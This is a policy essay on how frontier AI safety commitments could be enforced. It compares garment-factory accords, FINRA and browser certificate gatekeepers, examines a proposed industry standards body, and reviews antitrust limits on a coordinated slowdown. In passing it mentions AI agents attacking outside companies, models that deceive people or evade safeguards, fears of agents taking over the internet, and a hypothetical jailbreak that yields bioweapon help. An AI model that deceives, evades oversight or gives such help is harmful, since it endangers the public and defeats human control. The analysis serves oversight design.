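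The current Bangladesh agreement dates from November 2023 and lasts three years, with automatic renewal for three more (International Accord's *Bangladesh Safety Agreement*). Automatic renewal removes one occasion for brands to drift away, since they would otherwise have to be persuaded to sign again when the contract expired. In September 2026 the International Accord had a record 300 signatories, whose suppliers in Bangladesh and Pakistan employed over 3.4 million people. But joining is voluntary, and when the Pakistan programme came up for renewal in 2026, four brands, including Hugo Boss, indicated that they would not sign (IndustriALL's *Brands and trade unions renew Pakistan Accord*).

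AI companies could adopt the contract's central idea of giving the right to sue to someone who wants the promise kept. In an agreement among AI companies alone, each might overlook the others' violations, hoping they would overlook its own. An employees' organisation or a safety charity would have less reason to overlook violations, but it would need money for lawyers, and the promise would have to be precise enough for an arbitrator to judge.

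### Gatekeepers: how browsers enforce rules on the web

When someone visits a bank's website, their browser checks a digital certificate showing that the site really belongs to that web address. Companies called certificate authorities issue these certificates. Each browser relies on a list of authorities that its maker, or the maker of the operating system, has decided to trust. If an authority is not on the list, visitors to its customers' sites see a full-page security warning, so few businesses will buy its certificates.

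Certificate authorities and browser makers have agreed on rules through the CA/Browser Forum, a voluntary group, since 2005. A new rule needs votes from two-thirds of the authorities and a majority of the browser makers that take part in the ballot. The forum cannot fine an authority or remove it from a browser's list of trusted authorities, so each browser maker decides how to respond to a violation.

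The browser makers can also act without the forum's approval. In 2019 about two-thirds of the authorities that voted rejected a plan to reduce the harm from stolen or mistakenly issued certificates by limiting their lifetime to 398 days. Apple announced a few months later that Safari would reject new certificates valid for longer, and Google and Mozilla, the maker of Firefox, adopted the same limit. In 2025 the forum voted to reduce the maximum to 47 days by 2029, and no authority voted against it.

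**Symantec** was one of the largest certificate authorities, with more than 30% of valid certificates at the start of 2015. That year Google discovered that Symantec staff had issued certificates for google.com without permission during tests. The certificates appeared in a public log, which lets anyone look for mistakes. In March 2017 Google's engineers said Symantec had failed to supervise partners who had issued at least 30,000 certificates over several years. Symantec called this exaggerated and said only 127 were faulty.

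Google decided to stop trusting Symantec's certificates in Chrome, in stages ending in October 2018, and other browser makers followed. Symantec sold its certificate business to a competitor, DigiCert, in 2017 for $950 million and a stake of about 30% in DigiCert. Symantec's size delayed the full removal of its certificates, and Mozilla postponed its own final step in October 2018 because more than 1% of the million most popular websites still used them and Firefox users would have blamed Firefox for the warnings.

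**Entrust** lost its place more quickly. In March 2024 it learned that more than 26,000 of its certificates lacked a required piece of information. The forum's rules gave it five days to cancel them, but it at first argued that it did not need to. Outside experts questioned it for months on Mozilla's public bug tracker, where they also found that it had broken a series of earlier promises. On 27 June Google announced that Chrome would stop trusting new Entrust certificates that autumn, and the change applied to those issued after 11 November. Mozilla and Apple made similar decisions. Existing certificates worked until they expired, so customers had time to switch. Entrust sold its certificate business to another authority, Sectigo, in early 2025.

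The missing information had put nobody in danger. Google acted because Entrust had repeatedly failed to follow the rules and correct its mistakes, which suggested that it might handle a serious problem just as badly. A court or an arbitrator might have struggled to justify such a severe penalty for repeated small violations, but a browser maker only had to decide whether it still trusted the company.

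### Comparing the three

| | FINRA | Bangladesh Accord | Browser makers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can expel? | FINRA, subject to review by the SEC | Brands drop factories, while unions can take brands to arbitration but not expel them | Each browser maker separately |
| How fast? | Years if the firm fights, as Alpine has since 2019 | 15 to 17 months from filing a case to a settlement | Under five months for Entrust, 19 for Symantec |
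| Cost to the offender | The right to trade securities | For a factory, orders from every member brand; for one brand, $2.3 million | The whole certificate business |
| Can the offender avoid it by leaving? | No | A brand can decline to renew | No |
| Protection against unfair treatment | Hearings and appeals | A neutral chair and arbitrators | Public discussion, but no right of appeal |

The gatekeepers acted fastest largely because they did not have to prove a case to anyone. Conditions were also unusually favourable: public logs exposed many of the mistakes, browser makers earned nothing from the companies they removed, and websites could buy an equivalent certificate elsewhere. AI has several potential gatekeepers, but none has all these advantages.

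| Possible gatekeeper | What it could refuse | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Cloud providers | Computers for training and running models | Microsoft, Amazon and Google build their own models and have invested in AI companies |
| Chip suppliers, mainly Nvidia | New chips | Chips already delivered keep working, and Google designs its own |
| Insurers | Cover for damage that a model causes | A rich company can go without insurance, and past losses are too few to price a catastrophe |
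| Government buyers | Public contracts | A government may want fewer limits, as the Pentagon did |
| Large customers, such as banks | Contracts for models that lack a safety certificate | Each buys too little to matter alone |

Large customers are the closest equivalent to the browser makers. A bank can switch from one model to another fairly easily, and it has its own reasons to avoid an unsafe supplier. If many banks and hospitals required the same certificate, an AI company that lost it would lose a great deal of business. Insurers could add to this pressure by charging more to customers who use uncertified models, much as the nuclear industry's insurer rewards plants with good grades from INPO. Insurance would probably influence ordinary customers more than the frontier companies.

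Customers cannot stop a company from training a dangerous model and using it only internally, because they can refuse only what it sells. Cloud providers and chip suppliers could address that risk by cutting the company off, but they have the most serious conflicts of interest. Amazon would have to cut off Anthropic, which it partly owns and rents computers to. Google would gain from cutting off a competitor, so nobody would fully trust its reasons. Cloud providers also usually cannot see what a customer is training, and there is no public log of training runs.

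### When the gatekeeper is the problem

A party that can shut a company out of the market can also do so for bad reasons. Two courts disagreed about whether the Pentagon had excluded Anthropic for bad reasons.

Commercial gatekeepers can also be dangerous when they compete with the companies they judge. Google makes the most widely used browser and runs its own certificate authority, so it helps decide whether browsers trust its competitors' certificates. Neither Symantec nor Entrust showed that Google had acted for commercial gain, and rival browser makers reached the same conclusions from public evidence. The European Union still thought browser makers had too much discretion, and in 2024 it passed a law requiring browsers to recognise website certificates from authorities that European governments have approved. Hundreds of security researchers had objected to an earlier draft, warning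 that a government could use such certificates to spy on web traffic. Limiting a private gatekeeper's power may therefore give governments power that they could also abuse.

Several of the browser makers' habits would reduce the risk in AI. They publish their requirements in advance, discuss violations in public and usually give months of notice. Having several gatekeepers also helps, because a company that one treats unfairly may keep its place with the others. That protection disappears if they all agree to refuse the same company, and such an agreement could also violate the law on boycotts. An AI body could instead publish its findings and let each cloud provider, insurer and customer decide separately what to do. An accused company should also be able to appeal to someone who does not compete with it, which Symantec and Entrust could not do.

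## Designing a standards body for frontier AI

Customers and insurers can refuse a dangerous model only if someone they trust has tested it. Between June and September 2026, the leading AI companies produced three designs for a body that would set or run such tests. Each design had less government power behind it than the one before, and the latest, the planned Standards Authority for Frontier AI (SAFA), would have none.

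### From an aviation agency to an industry body

In June, Amodei argued in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that the dangers of AI were now clear enough for binding rules. Until then, Anthropic had mostly supported laws that make companies disclose their safety tests, because nobody knew what form the dangers would take. He based his proposal on the Federal Aviation Administration, which must certify an airliner before it can carry passengers. If a model was trained with more than a set amount of computing power, qualified outsiders would have to test it for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated AI research that could speed up the other three.

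If the tests revealed unacceptable risks, the government could block the release. The testers could work for a government agency or for private firms that the government authorises and inspects. Amodei wanted to limit the blocking power to the four dangers and to protect companies from political favouritism. His concern about favouritism is understandable, since the Pentagon had blacklisted his company in March.

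The Trump administration preferred a lighter approach. The president's June order set up a voluntary arrangement for companies to share models with federal evaluators and explicitly ruled out using it as a basis for compulsory licensing. According to Stanford's Hoover Institution, Trump had withdrawn a more ambitious draft because he did not want to hinder American leadership in AI.

On 14 July Hassabis, in *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, proposed a compromise. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, wanted a body like FINRA, which the industry would mostly fund and the federal government would oversee. It would gain power in stages:

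1. The body sets thresholds on a group of benchmarks. A model that reaches them counts as a frontier model, and its developer as a frontier lab.
2. Frontier labs voluntarily share each new model for review up to 30 days before release. The tests look for dangerous skills in biology and hacking, and for signs that the model deceives people or evades its safeguards.
3. Once the tests have proved reliable, a model has to pass them before anyone can deploy it in the United States.
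4. If the dangers become serious enough, the body coordinates a slowdown among the labs.

The tests would change perhaps every three months. At first the body would consult the labs when writing them, but it would eventually write its own and keep them secret, because a company that has seen the questions can train its model to do well on them.

The White House seemed interested in a FINRA-style plan. *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, an analysis by Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy for the Council on Foreign Relations, cites a Bloomberg report of 17 July that officials were reviewing one developed with the involvement of the treasury secretary, Scott Bessent. Officials drafted an executive order, but it stalled. Stan says it did not win enough support inside the administration, while 李 says it stalled after Meta's Mark Zuckerberg and Nvidia's Jensen Huang publicly opposed it. Both explanations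 come from unnamed people who spoke to The Information, and both could be true. The White House then reportedly told Google, Anthropic and OpenAI to agree on standards among themselves before the government got further involved.

### The September essay and the replies

On 12 September, Amodei (2026) went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier* and asked the whole industry to slow down. He said AI had been advancing much faster since the summer because it was helping to build its own successors, and he cited the attacks by OpenAI's agents on outside companies in July. He feared that a more capable group of agents could take over the entire internet within 6 to 12 months.

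He also said he had not supported a pause in 2023 because the models of that time were too weak to teach researchers much about controlling stronger ones, so companies would have had little use for the extra time. Current models misbehave in ways that researchers can study, and he thought an extra year or two could greatly reduce the danger.

His plan had three steps. Each company would give outside evaluators the access of an employee, as bank supervisors sometimes have. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and on limits to the pace of development, with government help where the law made this difficult. Finally, democratic governments would try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones.

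Altman and Musk endorsed the essay the same day. *Anthropic, OpenAI CEOs call for slowdown in AI development* (Berkowitz, 2026) notes that Anthropic is a major customer of Musk's data centres, so his support was not entirely disinterested. Hassabis also agreed. On 23 September, Altman told the UN Security Council that OpenAI would slow down and that frontier AI needed national and international standards. He had not published a design as detailed as the other two.

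The companies had begun discussing a joint body before the essay appeared, according to The Information's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Quietly Discussed an AI Safety Standards Body*. The essay and the replies later gave the project publicity and perhaps urgency.

### What is known about SAFA

OpenAI confirmed on 15 September that it was working with Anthropic and Google on a self-regulatory body based on Hassabis's idea (The Straits Times, *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body*, 2026). Almost all further details, including the name, the timetable and the lack of government oversight, come from unnamed people who spoke to The Information later that month.

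As proposed, SAFA would support outside testing before release, write rules for reporting safety and security incidents, turn the companies' earlier voluntary promises into specific practices, and set qualifications for auditors. The incident rules may be hard to write. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) points out that the United States passed a law on reporting cyber incidents in 2022 and four years later had still not settled which incidents the law covers.

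The working group was considering several people for chief executive, chair and scientific adviser, including Condoleezza Rice, a former secretary of state; Arati Prabhakar, who ran the White House science office under President Biden; and the investor David Friedberg. 金融界's *谷歌、OpenAI与Anthropic据称推进组建AI安全标准机构，暂定名前沿AI标准局* (2026) reports that the companies had approached Sriram Krishnan about becoming chief executive. Krishnan advised the Trump White House on AI until June and was previously a partner at the venture capital firm a16z. The group had not formally contacted everyone on its list.

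| | Amodei, June | Hassabis, July | SAFA, as reported in September |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which models? | Those above a threshold of computing power | Those above benchmark thresholds, open or closed, from any country | Those above thresholds that SAFA would set |
| Is testing compulsory? | Yes | Not at first | No |
| Who tests? | A government agency, or private firms it authorises | The body, with federal agencies and national laboratories | Undecided |
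| What happens if a model fails? | The government can block it | Nothing at first, but later the developer could not deploy it in the US | Not set out |

The companies hoped to launch SAFA by the end of 2026 or early in 2027. As of early December, it was unclear whether they had filled any of the posts, admitted other members or decided on penalties. SAFA copies FINRA's industry funding, but it has no law requiring firms to join and no agency supervising it, and FINRA's force comes from having both.

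Amodei evidently does not regard SAFA as enough, and in November outlined a law that would require risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, limits on how fast AI may improve itself, and slower development at the frontier. By then outside evaluators had started work inside Anthropic.

### Deciding which models count

A threshold based on computing power is easy to apply, because a company can estimate how much it will use and notify a regulator before training starts. But developers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less computing power, so a fixed threshold will increasingly miss dangerous models.

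Benchmark thresholds are based on what a model can do, which is closer to what matters. But nobody knows a model's score until the model exists, and by then its developer may already be using it internally. A company could also adjust a model to score just below the threshold. Hassabis hopes companies will want the prestige of being a frontier lab. That might attract a start-up looking for investors, but a company with hundreds of millions of users hardly needs it.

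The two methods work better together. The body could use computing power to decide who has to notify it before training, and benchmarks to decide how much testing the finished model needs.

Setting the thresholds would also give SAFA's founders some commercial power, since a small change could impose months of testing on a rival or exempt their own cheaper models. The founders did not expect Meta and many developers of open models, which anyone can download and modify, to join the first round of evaluations. A member may lose customers to one of those companies while its model is in testing. Their absence is less damaging than it would be in a joint refusal, but it gives members a reason to shorten the tests.

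### Choosing the board and paying for the work

If the founders appoint the board, they can start quickly and choose people who understand the technology, but few experts in this field are free of ties that could create conflicts of interest. The likely candidates for scientific adviser are both well qualified, and both have such ties. Beth Barnes runs METR, which might need SAFA's certificate to keep evaluating models. Paul Christiano sits on the board of OpenAI's foundation and advises the federal agency whose work SAFA might duplicate. SAFA could still require them to leave those posts or stay out of decisions that affect them.

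Government appointments would give the board more public authority but expose it to politics. Mullick (2026), in *Indian American Arvind Raman named Trump’s AI safety chief*, reports that the head of the government's AI testing centre resigned in July after three months. Long, staggered terms would make the board more stable.

Hassabis suggested giving seats to independent technical experts and to representatives of open-source developers. Nguyen and colleagues would add allied governments and public interest groups, because officials in Brussels or Tokyo are unlikely to accept standards from an American body that the industry controls. They also warn that a majority of public members is not enough, since those members may develop conflicts of interest over time.

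Their more unusual proposal concerns money. They compare companies that pay for their own evaluations to banks that paid agencies to rate their bonds before the financial crisis of 2008. The agencies had a reason to give high ratings because a dissatisfied bank could go elsewhere. To avoid this, Nguyen and his colleagues would separate three functions:

- **Standards.** A neutral group would define what "safe" and "tested" mean, using no money from AI companies.
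- **Testing tools.** The companies would pay for shared software and equipment, perhaps through the benchmark consortium MLCommons, so that different testers' results are comparable.
- **Evaluation.** Institutions with a record of public service would test the models. One possibility is to pair RAND, which has long experience of classified research, with the Center for Democracy & Technology, which works on civil rights.

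This separation is useful because the founders' influence matters most where they could lower the standard for everyone. A company gains much less control over the outcome by paying for a server than by paying the person who decides what counts as a pass. The standards group would also be fairly cheap to run, with perhaps a few dozen specialists, so a foundation or a modest government grant could support it.

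Neutral funding would be harder to find. Congress can cut a grant, and some of the largest donors to AI safety have also invested in AI companies. Nguyen and his colleagues say less about who would pay for the evaluations, which would probably be the most expensive of the three because large-scale tests need a lot of computing power and highly paid staff. If the companies pay, they should do so through a fixed levy on all members, and the body rather than the company should choose the tester.

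### Getting access and running the tests

Companies now decide for each release whether outsiders may examine a model, usually under a confidentiality agreement. An evaluator who is too critical may not get access to the next model. The first stage of Hassabis's proposal would not change this. Its wording, "up to 30 days before release", would allow a company to hand over a model two days before launch.

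Nguyen and his colleagues recommend a multi-year contract that covers both money and access, so that a company cannot quietly withdraw either. The contract would also cover models that a company uses only internally. To make it effective, each company could pay several years' fees in advance to an independent trustee and lose the money if it refused access. That would deter a small company more than a rich one, so the contract should also let other parties start arbitration against a company that refuses access.

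SAFA's working group had not decided whether the body should test models itself. If the body ran its own tests, it could compare companies on the same scale and keep its questions secret. But it would have to compete with the labs for staff, and an error in its tests could affect every model at once. If it only certified testers, several firms could share the work and check each other's methods, but companies might hire the most lenient firm. Amodei's version with private testers has the same risk unless inspectors notice the leniency.

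A reasonable compromise is for certified firms to run most of the tests, while the body assigns the firms to companies, keeps some secret tests of its own and repeats a random sample of the firms' tests. The government could assign the firms if it had legal authority, but SAFA could start by relying on a clause in its membership agreement.

There is also disagreement about what a certificate should cover. A model can change after its test through further training, new tools or different safeguards. Nguyen and his colleagues therefore prefer to certify a company's processes and continuous monitoring rather than a model at a single point in time. They think the science of testing is too immature to justify much confidence in a single result.

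The chemical industry's certified management systems had no clear effect on emissions or accidents, which is a serious warning against relying on process checks alone. An AI company could document a thorough testing process and still release a model that helps people make weapons. The body should check processes, but it should also require particular results in the few areas where tests are good enough, such as whether common jailbreaks defeat the safeguards.

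### Working with the government's testing centre

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US Commerce Department, already tests frontier models. Some members of SAFA's working group think CAISI lacks the resources for increasingly complicated tests and want to add tests of their own. They had not settled how the two bodies would divide the work.

Government staff can use intelligence about what terrorists or foreign governments are trying to do, so CAISI and the national laboratories are the natural choice for tests involving weapons and serious cyberattacks. SAFA could concentrate on incident reports, auditors' qualifications and companies' internal safety practices, which require less classified information. If the government and SAFA both tested for the same danger, a company might publicise whichever result was better, so they would need to agree in advance that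 the worse result counts until they have explained the difference.

Relying on a small agency is also risky. The Institute for Security and Technology analysed a proposed federal framework that would require a CAISI evaluation before a model's release. Under this framework, CAISI could not block a model, and a developer could release it if CAISI missed a deadline. A shortage of staff would therefore weaken the rule even while it remained in force.

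Secret findings need separate rules. Testing a frontier model, unlike examining a brokerage, might produce instructions for a weapon. A body with early access to every company's models would also be an obvious target for spies. Nguyen and his colleagues propose three levels of disclosure. The public would see ratings, the company would see detailed findings, and only people with security clearances would see findings about the most dangerous capabilities. A small group with clearances would pass on intelligence to help testers design better tests, but the government would not write the tests.

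They want these levels in place before the first secret finding, because officials tend to classify more and more when nobody has set limits. The danger for a coalition is that an embarrassing result could be classified as secret to hide it. To prevent this, the body should always publish whether a model passed, even when it cannot explain why.

### Objections to the plan

On 13 September, Aidan Gomez, chief executive of the Canadian AI company Cohere, accused the dominant American labs of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety. He agrees that AI needs guardrails but objects to leaving a "small group of companies in Silicon Valley" in charge of them, according to the Winnipeg Free Press article *Silicon Valley shouldn’t self-regulate on AI safety, Cohere CEO says* (2026).

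Hassabis had anticipated part of this criticism by exempting models below the frontier, including those from start-ups and universities, and by letting any organisation qualify as a frontier lab. Those provisions address who has to follow the rules, but Gomez also objected to who writes them. He is right on that point about SAFA as reported, because three competitors were choosing its leaders and functions. They could answer him by giving smaller companies seats, publishing draft standards for comment and letting companies appeal to people who do not work for their rivals. Both Gomez and the founders have commercial interests in the matter.

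Huang said on 14 September that predictions of AI destroying humanity were irresponsible and not "grounded on science". He has a commercial interest, since a slowdown would make buying Nvidia's chips less urgent, but this does not make him wrong. His objection is weak against tests for cyberattacks, since OpenAI's agents had already carried some out. It is stronger against tests for loss of control, where researchers disagree about what to measure. A standards body could help settle that disagreement, provided it admits how uncertain its early results are. Zuckerberg reportedly objected to new AI regulation in general. That objection applies less clearly to a voluntary body, although such a body could lead to compulsory rules.

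**Would a standards body end open models?** The investor Chamath Palihapitiya said Amodei's September essay made a case for stopping open source and concentrating power in Anthropic. Open models let universities, small firms and other countries use AI without depending on a few American companies. They are also harder to correct. If testers find a dangerous flaw after release, OpenAI can change a model that runs on its own servers, but nobody can recall downloaded copies of an open model. Users can also train away an open model's safeguards.

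Testers should therefore examine an open model with its safeguards removed. This makes the test harder for a powerful model to pass but makes little difference to a harmless one. Developers of open models will consider this unfair, but exempting them would let the most dangerous capabilities reach the public through the route that is hardest to control. A US body could not stop people downloading a foreign model, though a law could stop American cloud companies from offering it.

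Bill Gates said in September that self-regulation is not enough for AI, and Nick Clegg, a former Meta executive, also criticised it. *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026) proposes that federal agencies write a common scale of hazards within six months, with required safeguards for each level. It also proposes that independent examiners work inside the companies, much as Pentagon inspectors already work in contractors' factories.

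The best argument for SAFA is that it could start before Congress agrees on a law, and legislators could later adopt its tests. The companies could also learn which tests work while mistakes still do little harm. However, officials can use an industry body as a reason not to legislate, as happened with the utilities' voluntary plan for coal ash. The founders could reduce this risk by writing into SAFA's charter that they support a compulsory system and by setting a date for it.

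### A failed test ten days before release

An example shows how a voluntary body differs from a legal one. Suppose a company gives a model to testers on 31 May and plans to release it on 30 June. On 20 June the testers report that a common jailbreak makes the model give a novice reliable help with part of making a biological weapon. The company's main rival expects to release a similar model on 2 July. A new round of tests takes a week.

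| Date | Purely voluntary body | Body with legal backing |
|---|---|---|
| 20 June | Testers tell the company and the body | Testers also tell the government, and the company cannot release the model until it passes |
| 21 June | The company disputes the result but starts work on a filter | The company does the same, and can appeal |
| 23 June | The company sends the model back for another test | The company sends it back too, or takes longer to build a better filter |
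| 30 June | The filter stops most attempts but not all. The body advises a delay, and the company decides | The model has failed again, so the release does not go ahead |
| Mid-July | The model may have been public for two weeks | The company submits a stronger filter and releases the model if it passes |

Under the voluntary body, the company might still do the right thing. Its own safety policy may require stronger protection, its staff may protest, and a public failure could frighten customers. But it has promised investors a release, and its rival's model will go on sale two days later. Managers could persuade themselves that a filter that stops most attempts is good enough. If the testers signed a confidentiality agreement, the public might not learn that the model failed. Expelling the company would punish it only slightly and would end the body's access to its next model.

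Legal backing changes who benefits from delay. A company that may release a model unless someone stops it gains by arguing until the deadline, while a company that needs a pass first gains by fixing the problem quickly. The framework that the Institute for Security and Technology analysed would be compulsory, but the company could still release on 30 June, either because CAISI cannot block the model or because it has not finished. Whether a company needs a pass before release therefore matters more than whether the law makes the test compulsory. Requiring a pass also reduces the harm if a court requires an agency to review the body's decision, as one did with FINRA, because the model stays off the market during the review.

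A legal block can be wrong, though. Suppose companies submit 30 models a year, of which 3 are dangerous, and a test catches 80% of the dangerous ones but also fails 5% of the safe ones. On average, it will correctly fail 2.4 models a year and wrongly fail 1.35, so more than a third of its failures will be false alarms. Requiring a second, independent failure before blocking a model would reduce false alarms to about one every 15 years. But it would catch only 1.9 dangerous models a year, so an extra one would reach the public about every two years. A fast appeal that examines why the model failed is probably better than automatically requiring two failures.

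Governments can also abuse a power to block releases. *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, published by ARI, an advocacy group that supports federal AI rules, asserts that the Trump administration regularly prevents frontier releases on criteria it has not specified. If so, the United States already has a kind of legal or political veto, but without the published tests and appeals that would make it fair. If a statute limited the power to Amodei's four dangers, a company could challenge a block that was really motivated by the company's politics.

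Even under the legal version, the company in this example could keep using the model internally after sales had to stop on 20 June, including to help build the next one. Preventing this would require both a rule that covers internal use and evaluators inside the company to observe that use.

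## Staying within competition law

Two AI companies that agree to hold back their next models for three months are restricting supply, whether they want time for safety tests or want customers to keep paying for the old models. Competition law (antitrust law in the US) forbids most agreements of this kind between rivals, and US courts give little weight to a safety motive. An agreement to slow down is probably the riskiest thing that members of the planned Standards Authority for Frontier AI (SAFA) could sign, though SAFA could still do much of its work lawfully.

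### How the US rule works

Section 1 of the Sherman Act of 1890 prohibits contracts and conspiracies that restrain trade. A court first asks whether the companies agreed on anything. A company that acts alone does not violate section 1, even if its rivals then do the same. In *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007), the Supreme Court held that similar behaviour alone is not enough and a complaint must contain facts that suggest an agreement.

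But companies can agree without signing anything. In *Interstate Circuit v. United States* (1939), a cinema chain sent eight film distributors the same letter, which named all eight and asked each to impose the same restrictions on cheaper cinemas. The distributors largely complied. The Court inferred an agreement because each distributor knew that the others had received the same request and that the plan would work only if all of them took part.

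A company can break competition law by inviting a rival to collude, even if the rival never accepts. In 2006 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces competition law alongside the Justice Department, charged the advertising company Valassis with doing this. On a conference call with investors, its chief executive had described how Valassis would end a price war if its only rival did the same. This is a problem for AI developers that make conditional commitments. In June 2026 Anthropic wrote that it expected to "slow down or temporarily pause" if other developers near the frontier verifiably did so, and a hostile official could call that an invitation to collude.

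If there was an agreement, the court asks whether it is illegal *per se*, meaning illegal whatever the justification. Agreements to fix prices, divide up customers or limit output are illegal *per se*, as are some boycotts. Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, warns that a formal agreement to pause could count as a limit on output. Executives who make agreements that are illegal *per se* can go to prison for up to ten years, although prosecutors usually reserve criminal charges for secret cartels.

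Courts weigh most other agreements under the "rule of reason". The plaintiff has to show substantial harm to competition in a particular market. The companies can answer that the agreement helps competition, for instance by making a better product possible. The plaintiff can then reply that a less restrictive agreement would have achieved the same benefit. Defendants usually win. The law professor Michael Carrier found that between 1999 and 2009 courts dismissed 97% of such cases because the plaintiff had not shown harm to competition. A coalition's lawyers will therefore work hardest to keep its agreements out of the *per se* category.

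A company that loses to private plaintiffs pays three times the damage. The plaintiffs can collect the whole sum from any one member of the conspiracy, and that member has no right to make the others contribute, so a small company takes a large risk by joining. Courts also generally refuse to enforce an illegal agreement, so a fine for breaking an unlawful pause would be worthless.

### Why safety is a weak defence

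The National Society of Professional Engineers' code of ethics forbade members to discuss fees until a client had chosen an engineer. The society argued that price competition would lead to shoddy, dangerous work. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), the Supreme Court declined to consider whether this was true and called the argument "a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". Congress had already decided that competition serves the public, so an industry that disagrees has to ask Congress for an exception.

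AI companies defending a slowdown would make almost the same argument, that competition leads them to cut their tests short. No court has decided such a case, but Felstead sees some chance that a court would be more lenient toward a monitored pause triggered by a failed test, because most victims of an AI catastrophe would not be customers of the companies involved.

The engineers' case left room for professional rules that help competition work. A common safety test arguably does this, because customers can use the results to compare models. Courts therefore usually treat standard-setting more leniently than a ban on bidding, as long as no member uses the standard against competitors.

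*Allied Tube & Conduit v. Indian Head* (1988) arose from a vote at the National Fire Protection Association, a private body whose model electrical code many state and local governments turn into law. In 1980 the association voted on whether the code should allow plastic conduit, the tubing that protects electrical wires. Makers of steel conduit recruited 230 people to join and vote against the proposal, which failed by 394 votes to 390. A jury awarded a plastic conduit maker $3.8 million, before tripling. Allied Tube, a steel conduit maker, argued that it had only been lobbying for a law, but the Supreme Court upheld the award because the association was a private body whose members had commercial reasons to exclude a rival.

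SAFA's founders could face a similar claim if they set a threshold that covered a competitor's model but narrowly excluded their own. SAFA itself could also be liable. In 1982 the Supreme Court held the American Society of Mechanical Engineers liable after volunteers on one of its committees used an official letter to suggest that a competitor's boiler part was unsafe.

A certificate carries much more legal risk when members agree to refuse to deal with anyone who lacks it. In *Radiant Burners* (1961), the Supreme Court let a manufacturer sue after a gas industry association refused to approve its burner and gas companies refused to supply gas for it. Two years later the Court ruled against the New York Stock Exchange, which had made its members cut their telephone lines to a dealer without giving him a reason or a hearing. The exchange had legal duties to police its members, but no government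 agency reviewed that decision. Brokers' self-regulators now have considerable protection because the SEC supervises them, but SAFA would have none because no agency would supervise it.

### The lawsuit of September 2026

On 18 September, six days after Amodei's essay calling for a slowdown, four subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI). They want to represent paying users of Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok across the United States, according to *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026). Law360's *AI Cos. Hit With Antitrust Suit Over Deal To 'Pace The Frontier'* reports that the four live in Florida and California.

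They claim that the companies reached an agreement, mostly on 12 September, when the heads of the other three publicly endorsed Amodei's proposals. They argue that slower progress makes a subscription worth less than it would be if the companies were still competing at full speed. They do not object to companies asking the government for regulation or an exemption. Their lead lawyer, Nick Rowley, says that AI "could kill us all" if private agreements between powerful companies control its safety.

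The plaintiffs would probably have most difficulty proving that there was an agreement. The executives said publicly that development should slow down, but they named no date, limit or penalty, and people who share an opinion have not necessarily made a deal. The plaintiffs' best evidence may be that OpenAI and Anthropic each delayed training afterwards. OpenAI can point to a security problem of its own, but Anthropic cannot, so Anthropic's lawyers would want documents showing that it decided alone.

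The plaintiffs also have to estimate the value of a model that was never released. Suppose 20 million subscribers pay $20 a month, and a court finds that a slowdown made six months of service worth 5% less. Damages would be $120 million, or $360 million after tripling. Frontier companies could afford that, but a smaller member of a coalition might settle early and hand over its correspondence with the others.

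As of early December it was unclear whether the court had ruled on any part of the case. Even a weak lawsuit can discourage cooperation, since the plaintiffs may demand internal messages if the judge lets the case go ahead.

### The request for an exemption

Amodei anticipated the problem, writing in the essay that the government did not have to take part in the companies' discussions but would need to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". Altman replied that OpenAI saw no need to wait for an exemption before starting work. The request seems to have later grown well beyond permission to talk. Law360 reported that by early October AI companies had approached both Congress and federal regulators about a broad exemption that would cover a coordinated slowdown.

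Officials were hostile to the request. Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the FTC, said on 15 September that "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of companies that want new regulations and an antitrust exemption at the same time. He was giving a personal opinion and did not name Anthropic (Godoy, 2026, *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*). The administration later called the request "moat-digging", meaning an attempt to keep challengers out. Josh Hawley, a Republican senator, told a hearing that there was "no world" in which he would let such powerful companies collaborate free of antitrust law.

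Ferguson's worry about combining regulation with an exemption makes sense. Regulation can make it harder for newcomers to enter a market, and an exemption can let the companies already in it stop competing with each other. Together they could leave customers with no protection. But this objection is much weaker against a waiver that only lets safety teams discuss a dangerous flaw.

David Sacks, an investor who formerly advised President Trump on AI, argued that the companies needed no exemption because each is free to slow down alone. He is right about the law, but slowing down alone may not work. Anthropic wrote in June that a lone pause "would change who the front-runner is". The delays at OpenAI and Anthropic partly support Sacks, since both companies acted without an exemption, but a company that stopped for a year while its rivals continued would lose far more.

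### Lawful routes that already exist

Evan Miller, a lawyer at Vinson & Elkins, argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that AI companies have more room to work together on safety than the debate about a waiver suggests. The existing routes protect very different things.

A company acting alone can delay a model, refuse a contract or publish a red line whenever it likes. To make clear that it decided independently, it should record its reasons and avoid discussing its plans privately with rivals. Announcing a delay that has already begun is safer than offering to delay if rivals do the same.

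In *Eastern Railroad Presidents Conference v. Noerr* (1961), the Supreme Court protected railways that had campaigned jointly for laws against their competitors in trucking. AI companies can therefore lobby together for a compulsory slowdown, even one that would hurt their rivals. "Pacing the Frontier" was a request to the government, and Axios reported that Altman said OpenAI had helped to shape its wording. The protection covers only the request, so the companies cannot adopt the proposed limits among themselves if Congress ignores it.

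Before acting on a plan, companies can describe it to the Justice Department, which replies with a "business review letter" stating whether it currently intends to sue. The FTC gives similar advisory opinions. Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* objects that these replies often take months and do not prevent private lawsuits or claims under state law. The agencies can commit to faster replies, as they did in 2020, when both promised to answer requests about COVID-19 projects within seven days. They could also issue general guidance, as they did for cybersecurity in 2014. In late 2024 they withdrew their guidelines on collaboration between competitors, and they have since asked the public what should replace them.

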